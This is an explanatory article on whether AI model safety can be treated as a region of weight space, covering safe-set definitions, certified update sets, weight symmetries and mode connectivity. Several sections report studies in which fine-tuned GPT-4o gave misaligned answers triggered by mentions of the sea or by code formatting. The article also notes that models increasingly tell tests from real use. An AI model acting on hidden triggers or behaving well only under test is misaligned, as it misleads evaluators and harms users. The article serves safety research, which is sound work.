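# Can the Safety of an AI Model Be Described as a Region of Its Weight Space?

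## What it means for a safety property to be a region

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between two of the network's processing units. Pythia 31M, a very small language model, has about 31 million weights, and large models have many billions. The weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point, much as two numbers give a point on a map. The space of all these points for one network design is its weight space, and every model anyone could train with that design is a point in it.

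Developers mostly judge a model's safety by giving it prompts and grading the answers. If the models that behave well were in one part of weight space and the models that behave badly were elsewhere, a developer could also check where a model's weights lie. Whether this is possible depends on what "part of weight space" means.

### How training moves a model

Training starts from random weights and improves them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The loss of a language model is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight went up or down a little, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. With θ for the full list of weights, L for the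 loss and η for the step size, one step is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

so that a training run is a path through weight space.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this path into stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model, mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the others. Safety training uses these methods to train a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise be honest and useful.

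Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, called an adapter. A network's weights are arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices, and the adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a full update consists of 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter has one matrix of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, which together contain 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. The result, W + BA, is still an ordinary point in weight space, but training can reach only points whose difference from the starting model can be written as such a product.

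Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, even when the data looks harmless, according to earlier work cited in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, compared with 0% before.

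### The safe set

To ask where the safe models are, one first has to say which models count as safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, supply the parts for a definition. Let φ(θ, x) be a score for the behaviour of the model with weights θ on the prompt x, where lower is better. Let P be a distribution of prompts, and δ the highest average score that the tester will accept. The safe set is then

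S(φ, P, δ) = { θ : the average of φ(θ, x) over prompts x drawn from P is at most δ }.

The score can be anything a tester can measure. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a fine-tuned model answers a set of open-ended questions, and its misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a second language model judges to be misaligned. Another possible score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use one minus the accuracy on a task, a score with no special connection to safety.

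The definition does not fix P or δ, and the safe set changes with both. Suppose a network has just two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. It misbehaves with probability a² on ordinary prompts and b² on prompts about the sea. If a share s of the test prompts is about the sea, the score is (1 − s)a² + sb². With δ at 1% and no sea prompts in the test (s = 0), every network with a between −0.1 and 0.1 passes, whatever the value of b, so the safe set is a strip across the space. A test with only sea prompts gives a strip at right angles to it. If one prompt in ten is about the sea, the set is an ellipse about three times as long in the direction of b as in the direction of a. Lowering δ to 0.1% shrinks this ellipse to about a third of its length and width.

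A real model behaves in much this way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. They then asked the model general questions in a plain version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions. Among the sea versions, 4.3% of answers were misaligned for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% for one about guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but something like stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

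The three sea questions average 4.8%. Whether the model belongs to the safe set then depends on how many of them the test includes and where the tester draws the line:

| Prompts in the test | Average score | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions only | 0% | inside | inside | inside |
| Sea questions only | 4.8% | inside | outside | outside |
| One sea question in ten | 0.48% | inside | inside | outside |
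| One sea question in a hundred | 0.048% | inside | inside | inside |

A tester who looked at the worst question instead of the average would put the model outside the region at 5% as well. The figures are rough because Dubiński and colleagues picked these three questions out of eight for display, and with about a hundred answers to each question, the percentages represent only a handful of answers. The pattern is better supported, because the same team found a much larger gap with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but an instruction to format the answer as Python code raised the rate to 25% at the 90% mixture.

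The distribution that matters most is the one a model will meet in use, which nobody has in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance before release and performance in the world, and notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test has the same structure as the fish model, except that the trigger is signs of real use instead of the sea. It lies in the safe set for the test distribution but not in the one for real use.

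### Five conditions

Any testable property defines a set of models in this way, even one as arbitrary as giving mostly answers with an even number of words. If any set of points counts as a region, then safety is a region by definition, but knowing this is of no use, because the only way to find out whether a model is in the region is to run the test. The term "region" is useful only for a part of weight space that someone can describe more briefly than by testing each of its points. Five conditions make the claim that safety is a region substantive, and each could turn out to be false.

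The set of safe models must have a short description, such as all models within a certain distance of a reference model, all models on one side of a flat surface, or a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. In the literature that Li and colleagues review, "safety region" instead means the subset of a single model's weights that govern its safety behaviour. A list of those weights would also describe part of the safe set if holding them fixed kept the model safe while the others changed. Li and colleagues tested whether methods for finding such subsets give the same answer for different collections of harmful prompts. With ten collections, the share of all identified components that were common to all ten was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case it was 0.01. This is a strict test, because one unusual collection lowers the whole share, but the list of weights to freeze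 evidently still depends on the prompts, as the safe set does.

A region's size gives one measure of how much information is needed to describe it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that random initial weights have about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing among networks that behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M. The negative logarithm of that chance is the amount of information needed to specify this neighbourhood, about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 needed to write down each weight in a common format. Their method tends to underestimate the size of a neighbourhood, so the true number of bits may be lower. A model can also pass a safety test without matching all of Pythia's predictions, so the set of safe models may be vastly larger than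 this neighbourhood. However, even a large set can have a boundary too irregular for any short rule to describe.

The safe set must also be connected, so that a continuous path joins any two of its points without leaving the set. If it consists of separate pieces, a description of the piece around one model doesn't help with a model in another. Researchers can easily build connectedness into a definition. Scherlis and Belrose, for instance, count only the points that a straight line from the trained model can reach while the behaviour stays within the limit. This guarantees that the neighbourhood is connected, but other good models may still lie beyond a stretch of bad ones.

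Real models need a margin, a distance that their weights can move in any direction while the model remains safe. A model with weights θ has a margin ρ if the average score of θ + ε is at most δ for every change ε of length up to ρ. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) applies this idea to training by lowering the alignment loss under the worst weight change within a set radius, restricted to directions that matter for safety. The probabilities that a network assigns to its answers vary continuously with its weights, so any model that scores strictly below δ has some margin, possibly a small one. Whether this margin is large compared with the distance that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights is an open question.

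Capability complicates the definition of a safe region. A network with random weights produces gibberish, which contains no usable harmful advice, so nearly all of weight space is safe by most misalignment scores. A map of the safe set could therefore just show where networks stop working. Developers want to know whether a boundary between good and bad conduct runs through the competent models. Li and colleagues found a similar problem within single models. When they removed from each safety subset the weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, the agreement between subsets found with different collections of prompts fell further, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.

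Finally, someone must be able to check membership from the weights more cheaply or more reliably than by testing behaviour. Testing is not especially expensive. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that N independent test samples certify the limit δ with confidence 1 − β if the measured average is at most

δ − √( ln(1/β) / 2N ).

The test in Dubiński and colleagues' work usually has eight questions with a hundred answers each, so N = 800. At 95% confidence the correction is 4.3 percentage points, so this formula cannot certify a limit below 4.3% even when none of the answers are bad. A sharper calculation for that case lowers the limit to about 0.4%, and about 3,000 answers with none bad would certify a limit of one in a thousand. Evans thinks even that rate is too high for a product with a billion monthly users. At one answer per user, it would mean a million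 bad answers a month. However, a large developer can collect far more than 3,000 answers.

Testing gives a guarantee only for prompts from the distribution that the tester sampled. A million plain questions would not have exposed the fish model if none of them mentioned the sea. Reliability is therefore the more valuable half of the condition. It is also the harder half, because designers of a check on the weights have to calibrate it against models already labelled safe or unsafe, and those labels come from a behavioural test that also samples only some prompts. The check also requires access to the weights, which Dubiński and colleagues did not have for GPT-4o because they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's online service.

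### What a region would be good for

One use is to monitor a training run. OpenAI hopes for an "early warning system" for misalignment during training, although its proposal relies on the network's internal activity and not directly on the weights. OpenAI's researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and needed only 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code to bring its misalignment score back to 0%. A model can thus cross the boundary of a safe set within a few dozen steps, so a developer who wants to see it happen needs a check that takes little enough compute to run frequently. Knowing the margin would help here too, because the developer could see the model approaching the boundary before it crossed.

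Another is to limit later updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a connected set around a model, prove that every point in it meets a stated requirement, and move any update that would leave the set back to a point inside it. This works whatever data or training method produced the update, so a company could let customers fine-tune its model and still guarantee that it meets the requirement. Here the short description is essential because the program has to calculate where the boundary lies. A generous margin is also essential, because a set containing only the original model satisfies the definition but permits no updates.

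The same construction could certify an updated model without a new round of tests. Full retesting may cost too much or take too long, and sometimes the organisation updating the model no longer has the data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow makers of medical software to plan model updates ahead if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe. They also consider systems that must stay available. If someone finds a vulnerability in one, an operator with a certified set could install a correction at once instead of taking the model offline. The certificate would still cover only the prompts and the limit used to produce it.

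## What mathematics says about symmetry and connectedness

A network can compute exactly the same function with many different settings of its weights. These settings all get the same score on any test of behaviour, so a safe set that contains one of them contains them all. If they are scattered across weight space, the safe set may have no short description and may not be connected. Researchers have studied this mostly for the training loss, and much of what they found appears even in a network with two weights.

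### One hidden unit

The network multiplies its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so f(x) = a·b·x. If it should return its input unchanged, the solutions are all points with ab = 1, and a suitable loss is L = (ab − 1)². In the plane with coordinates a and b, the solutions form two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged and moves each curve onto the other. This flip is a weight symmetry, which is a change of the weights that leaves the network's input-output function the same.

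The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 1. Every other continuous path between the branches also reaches a loss of 1, because a must go from positive to negative and the loss is 1 when a = 0. If a tester accepts only networks with a loss below some limit smaller than 1, the acceptable networks lie in two separate pieces, even though the networks in both pieces compute exactly the same functions.

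Each branch has its own symmetry, because multiplying a by a positive number c and dividing b by c also preserves the product. This rescaling connects any two solutions on a branch by a path of zero loss, but the loss can be high on the straight line between them. The midpoint of (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is (5.05, 5.05), where the product is 25.5 and the loss is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss on such a line can be arbitrarily high in any network whose last two layers have this scaling symmetry, even when both ends belong to the same connected piece. If the line joins rescaled copies of one solution, the loss stays bounded as long as the weights are bounded.

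Scaling also changes a model's margin. If ab may be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the weights at (1, 1) can move by about 0.07 in any direction. At (100, 0.01), a change of 0.001 in b reaches the limit. The two networks compute the same function, so a model's behaviour alone does not determine its margin.

### Two hidden units

With a second hidden unit the network becomes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and its solutions satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. The old solution (1, 1) is now a = b = (1, 0), with the second unit idle, and (−1, −1) is a = b = (−1, 0). The path

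a = b = (cos t, sin t), with t going from 0 to π,

joins them. Since cos²t + sin²t = 1, the loss is zero all the way. The second unit takes over the work while the first changes sign. The straight line still fails, because halfway along it all four weights are zero.

All solutions of this larger network form one connected set. Let u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2. Then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = |u|² − |v|², so a solution consists of any v and any u of length √(1 + |v|²). With two hidden units, the vectors u of a given length form a circle, which is connected. With one hidden unit, u is a single number that must equal √(1 + v²) or −√(1 + v²), so the solutions form two separate pieces.

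Two trained models have mode connectivity if the loss stays low along some path between them, and linear mode connectivity if it stays low along the straight line. The two solutions here have mode connectivity but not linear mode connectivity. A chain of straight segments with corners on the circle can approximate the curve between them. The highest loss along the chain is 0.25 with two segments, 0.02 with four, and 0.0006 with ten. Researchers search for such paths in real networks.

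Depth can split the solutions further. Zhao and colleagues consider networks without nonlinear units in which all l layers have the same width as the input and output, and show that the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. The sign of each weight matrix's determinant separates the pieces, as the sign of a did before. The determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the layer loses information. If the layers have at least two units, reordering the units is enough to bring any two solutions into the same piece. With three layers of one weight each, the solutions form four pieces, but adding a connection that lets the input skip the first two layers reduces these to three.

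For networks with nonlinear units, most of the theorems show that enough width removes the separation. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Nguyen that covers deep networks whose first hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. Language models have far more training examples than units in any layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Baturin (2026) proves a weaker guarantee that doesn't require this minimum width. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units, the rise in loss that separates near-optimal solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)), up to a constant factor. With ten inputs, halving this bound requires 2,048 times as many units.

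### The symmetries of real networks

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. The next layer receives the same numbers in a different order, but its weights have been reordered to match, so it computes the same result. A layer of 4,096 interchangeable units has 4,096! orderings, about 10^13,020, and the counts for different layers multiply.

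Some kinds of unit allow additional weight changes that leave the network's output the same. If a unit's response to −z is the negative of its response to z, as with the tanh function, its incoming and outgoing weights can all change sign. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so its incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive factor c if its outgoing weights are divided by c.

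Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have rotation symmetries. Their layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream, which can be treated as an arrow in space. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the normalisation steps between layers in a form that depends only on the arrow's length. One can then rotate the arrow, and turn every matrix that reads or writes it to match, without changing any output. Inside the attention mechanism, which decides how much each word draws on the others, two matrices affect the output only through their product, so any invertible matrix can be inserted between them if it is followed by its inverse, which cancels it.

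These symmetries make plain distance a poor guide to how differently two models behave. Shuffling the units of a layer leaves a network's behavior unchanged, but can move its weights as far from the original as those of an unrelated network. For weights that look like random numbers around zero, both distances are about 1.4 times the length of the layer's weight vector. Two independent training runs start from different random weights, so unit 17 need not do the same job in both. A rule such as "all models within distance r of this safe model" would exclude nearly all shuffled copies of that model. A useful description of a region must either allow for the symmetries or apply only to models whose units already correspond.

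### Barriers and unit matching

The barrier between two models θ_A and θ_B measures how much worse the models between them are:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − (λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)) ].

Each weight of the model λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B is a mix of the corresponding weights of A and B. The formula subtracts the loss this model would have if the loss changed evenly between A and B. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the one-unit network, the barrier B is 1. For a bent path, the points on the path replace the mixed weights. With a safety score in place of L, the formula gives a barrier in unsafe behaviour.

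One path with a low barrier is enough to show that two points are connected. Showing that two points are separated requires an argument that covers all paths, like the one about the sign of a, because a search that has found only high barriers may have missed a path with a low one.

Matching two models' units before mixing their weights can remove a barrier that comes only from the order of the units. In the two-unit network, suppose model A has a = b = (1, 0) and model B has a = b = (0, 1). They compute the same function with different units. Halfway between them, a = b = (½, ½), so the output is half the correct value and the loss is 0.25. Swapping B's two units makes the models identical, which reduces the barrier to zero.

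In a real network, nobody knows the right order beforehand. Weight matching pairs each unit of A with a unit of B so that their incoming and outgoing weights are as similar as possible overall. For a single layer, this is the problem of assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, which a standard algorithm solves exactly. But the pairing in one layer affects the comparison in the next, so the program goes through the layers repeatedly and may miss the best overall solution. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. In learned matching, a program trains the reordering, along with any rotations, to lower the loss of models near the middle of the line.

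### From curves to straight lines

In 2018, two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found curves of nearly constant loss between separately trained image classifiers. Earlier pictures of the training loss had suggested isolated valleys with high ground between them. Garipov's group used simple curves and chains of straight segments. Draxler's group used a program called AutoNEB, which places several models along the straight line between two trained ones, ties each to its neighbours as if by springs, and moves them sideways to lower loss. It adds more models wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high.

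In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied the straight lines between trained networks in weight space. They trained one network for a while, made two copies, and continued training each copy with the examples in a different order. When the shared training was long enough, loss stayed low along the straight line between the two finished networks. The shared training could be a small fraction of the whole run.

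Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that permutations account for the barriers between networks with no shared training. If so, any two solutions that ordinary training finds would have linear mode connectivity once their units are in the right order. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues supported this a year later with a set of matching methods called Git Re-Basin. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), however, Git Re-Basin worked only in networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation, but Kiss and colleagues found that barriers between image classifiers of normal or double width stay large after matching.

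Models that come from one parent mostly avoid the problem, because unit 17 already has a role in the parent and a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to move that role to another unit. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks a shared pretrained start as the most important factor for strong connectivity among language models, and adds that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) provides a fairly demanding test by comparing two language models that started from the same weights but were fine-tuned by different methods. One used GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and the other used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Average task accuracy did not dip significantly at any of three points on the line between the two models.

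Three points could miss a narrow dip, and accuracy on the trained tasks measures only part of a model's behaviour. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also predicts that fine-tuned models will connect, since they share a long training history, but notes that this doesn't guarantee that arbitrary fine-tuned models can be merged safely. Even so, within one family of fine-tuned models, distance is a rough guide to how much models differ, and the straight line between two models usually passes through others that work. Regions such as the certified sets of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which surround a single starting model, rely on this.

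### Results for newer kinds of model

For independently trained transformers, reordering units isn't enough. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small language models of the GPT-2 design on books. They then measured the barrier on the straight line after different kinds of matching:

| Matching before mixing | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
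|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The loss of a language model is a logarithm, so a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst mixed model gives the correct next word a typical probability about 77 times lower than the original models do. Even after the best matching, the straight line between the models has a barrier of 0.41, which means the probability is still about a third lower.

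A single bend in the path between two models removes most of the barrier. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text collections. After matching, the barriers on the straight line between models ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. They fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 when the program could also choose a third model as a corner joining two straight pieces.

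The same team asked whether the training algorithm determines where in weight space a model ends up, comparing AdamW, a standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one that spreads its changes more evenly over the directions in a weight matrix. They proved that, for wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions within the weight limits associated with either optimizer form a connected set. They also constructed a case with only two hidden units in which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces, and any path between them must reach a loss of at least ½. The larger language models they trained, with about 50 million weights, behaved like the wide networks. At the sampled points along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. A measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses rose from 61 to 140 along the same path, so weights can clearly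 reflect how a model was trained even where the loss shows no boundary.

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several small networks, the experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes for a given input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that under mild conditions the gating has only two symmetries: reordering the experts along with their gate weights, and adding the same amount to every expert's gate score. To align two models, their method matches the experts first, then the hidden units inside each matched pair. With four experts there are 24 possible orders, and the order this produced ranked on average between second and fifth best. The remaining excess barrier was at most 3.4% of the difference between unmatched mixing and the best order. This is a weaker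 test than the one on transformers, because the two models shared all their weights except those in the inserted expert layers, which were trained separately.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, also used curved paths to connect two independently trained diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, and two small models that match images with captions. Their program moves a few layers of one model slightly towards the other, restores the spread of the weights, and retrains until the loss is low again, repeating these steps thousands of times. The highest training loss along the path was 0.03 for the diffusion models and 0.09 for the caption models, compared with 0.17 and 6.69 on AutoNEB's paths between the same models. With AutoNEB alone, the caption models would have looked disconnected. The new paths took 59 and 77 hours to compute,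 and each ended close to the second model in its pair but did not reach it exactly.

Given these findings, the good solutions of a wide network are probably connected, at least by curves. The evidence for independently trained language models comes from networks with tens of millions of weights, so applying it to models a thousand times larger is an extrapolation.

### Paths that training does not follow

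Networks rarely drift along low-loss paths during long training, even though such paths are common. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to the combination of noise and curvature. The noise arises because each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the step's direction partly random. Curvature is how fast the loss bends upward as the weights move along a direction.

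Their simplest model is a valley with a level floor. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from its centre line, and let the loss be ½g(y)x². The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0, but the walls are steeper where g(y) is larger. Noise of strength T keeps pushing the network up the walls. The slope then drives it back towards the floor and also slightly along the valley, towards the wider part. The average force along the valley is proportional to

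−T · g′(y) / g(y),

where g′ is the rate at which g changes. The force points towards lower curvature and disappears when there is no noise. In training, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The one-unit network has such a valley. Along its positive branch, the curvature across the valley is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Noise of this simple kind would push the weights towards (1, 1), although every point on the branch has zero loss. On the circular path of the two-unit network, the curvature is the same everywhere, so this noise would not push the weights along the path.

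To test which case real networks resemble, Di Carlo and colleagues computed AutoNEB paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Inside the paths, the loss was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply. They then started training from points inside a path and moved the network back onto the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted toward the nearer end, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. Near that end, it kept drifting even though the loss increased.

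The team also repeated Frankle's experiment. As the shared part of training grew longer, the rise in loss on the straight line between the two networks faded sooner than the rise in curvature. Two networks can therefore have almost no loss barrier between them and still be unlikely to drift toward each other. The team calls this effect entropic confinement, and it makes a crossing very improbable but not impossible.

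The evidence for this explanation is good, but it covers only image classifiers and particular paths. Without the repeated correction, the networks left the path in other directions, and paths that other methods find might have a different curvature. Still, the result implies that even if a low-loss path connects a safe model to an unsafe one, further training on the same data won't necessarily follow it. Confinement also doesn't protect a safe model from fine-tuning on other data, because the new data changes the loss, which may then slope along the path.

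### Training loss and other inputs

Nearly all of these results concern the loss on training data or similar test data, but a safety test may use very different inputs. Suppose the small network has a second input z with its own weight c, so that f(x, z) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x + cz, and z is zero in every training example. Then the training loss doesn't depend on c. Increasing c from 0 to 5 meets no barrier, yet it changes the output for z = 1 by 5. If safety requires that this output change by at most 0.1, the safe models are a thin slice of the connected set of perfect solutions.

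Something similar can happen in large networks, because the signals that reach a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has inputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that some weight changes then barely affect the output on inputs the network encounters but alter it substantially on others. Such changes act as symmetries only for the training data.

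Small networks that learn arithmetic are a well-known example. They may reach low loss on their training examples long before they reach it on new problems of the same kind, a delay known as grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joins independently trained models for addition modulo 97 by paths with a training loss below 0.0015, and attributes the delay to low-loss regions that do not line up.

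The diffusion models' behaviour can change while their loss barely does, even on the task they were trained for. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 models along their path. The training loss hardly changed, but images from the models in the middle were generally less realistic, by a standard measure, than those from the two ends. Zhao and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that models with equal loss can rely on different features of their inputs. A path with no barrier in training loss may therefore leave the safe set and return to it, which can be detected only by scoring the models' behaviour along the path.

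## Experiments that join models that behave differently

Two models can do equally well on their training data and still differ on inputs that training did not cover. If such models lay in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss, a developer could tell them apart by measuring the loss along a path between them, without first having to think of prompts that reveal the difference. Researchers have looked for such basins in text and image classifiers, and more recently they have mixed safe and unsafe language models.

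### Text classifiers that learned different rules

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, with 100 copies for each of two tasks and 48 for a third. Within a task, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in the two larger groups, the starting weights of the final layer. Each task had an ordinary test set and a diagnostic set on which shortcuts fail.

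In the first task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", and a model that only checks for shared words accepts both. The diagnostic set, HANS, contains many such pairs. The second task, QQP, is to spot duplicate questions, and its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with the words reordered, which sometimes changes the meaning. The third, CoLA, is to recognise unacceptable English such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". Its diagnostic sentences come from linguistics papers not used in the training set.

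For each pair of models, the team measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between them, on 512 random examples of the ordinary task. The barrier B compares the loss on the line with the loss at its two ends, so it can miss a hump between two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over θ₁ and θ₂ on the line from θ_A to θ_B of B(θ₁, θ₂).

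Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so B is zero. But the convexity gap is 0.15, because the loss rises by that much between the two dips.

The team's definition of a basin uses the same idea. In an ε-convex basin, mixing any number of models in any proportions gives a loss at most ε above the same mix of their losses, so any two models in the basin have a convexity gap of at most ε. Small gaps between all pairs don't guarantee a basin, though, because a mixture of three models can exceed this limit even when no mixture of two does.

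A standard clustering program, using the convexity gap as the distance between models, split each collection into two groups. In the table, the QQP and CoLA scores measure correctness, with a maximum of 1.

| Task and test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, shared-word pairs in HANS | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary test | 0.879 | 0.872 |
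| QQP, reordered questions | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary test | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The match between basin and behaviour is clearest on MNLI. The 12 models in the smaller group treat a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The larger group makes more use of grammar, but its models are more likely to wrongly accept "the dog barks" as following from "unless the dog barks, the cat sleeps", because the shorter sentence is a grammatical part of the longer one. The two basins therefore correspond to two kinds of shortcut, and neither contains only well-behaved models. A model's basin predicted its use of the shared-word shortcut much better than how sharply the loss rises around that model.

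The other two tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the groups differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and a model's ordinary test score predicted its convexity gaps better than its diagnostic score did. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one of the 48 models.

Juneja and colleagues also repeated the QQP comparison at three stages of fine-tuning. Shortcut models near the boundary between the groups tended to move towards the group that generalised better, while models deep inside either group moved closer to its centre. So longer training would not fix every run, and it may be possible to predict a run's final behaviour early. For MNLI, convexity gaps computed from the training loss alone also predicted accuracy on HANS. A developer could sort runs into groups without a diagnostic set, but would still need one to tell which group behaves well.

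This result may not hold for models other than BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size after fine-tuning but no clear groups. Training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network also removed most of the grouping. The distance between the weights separated the original groups about as well as the convexity gap did, so the barrier may not be the property that matters.

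Juneja and colleagues easily found bent paths between the two MNLI basins on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, so the basins are connected within the set of good models. The HANS loss peaked on such a path, whereas on the straight line the ordinary loss peaked and the HANS loss did not. The barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't show that the low-loss set, or the safe set, is disconnected.

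### Image classifiers that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to behave differently. They added to each CIFAR-10 image a small box whose position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images learns to rely on the box, while one trained on the original images has to rely on the object. The team then moved the box at random, or kept it and swapped the picture underneath. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same set of such changes leaves the loss of both unaffected.

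A simple curve of low loss joined the box network to the object network. The straight line between them had a loss barrier, even after the team matched the two networks' units. The team also proved that a low-loss path always exists between models that use different features, provided the network is large enough.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models use different features if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for weight symmetries. They proved this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their experiments with larger networks agree. In one experiment, they took a network that relied on a box in its training images and fine-tuned it on images without boxes. With small and medium learning rates, a straight low-loss line usually still joined the fine-tuned network to the original, and the network still relied on the box. With a large learning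 rate, the loss rose along that line, and the network stopped using the box.

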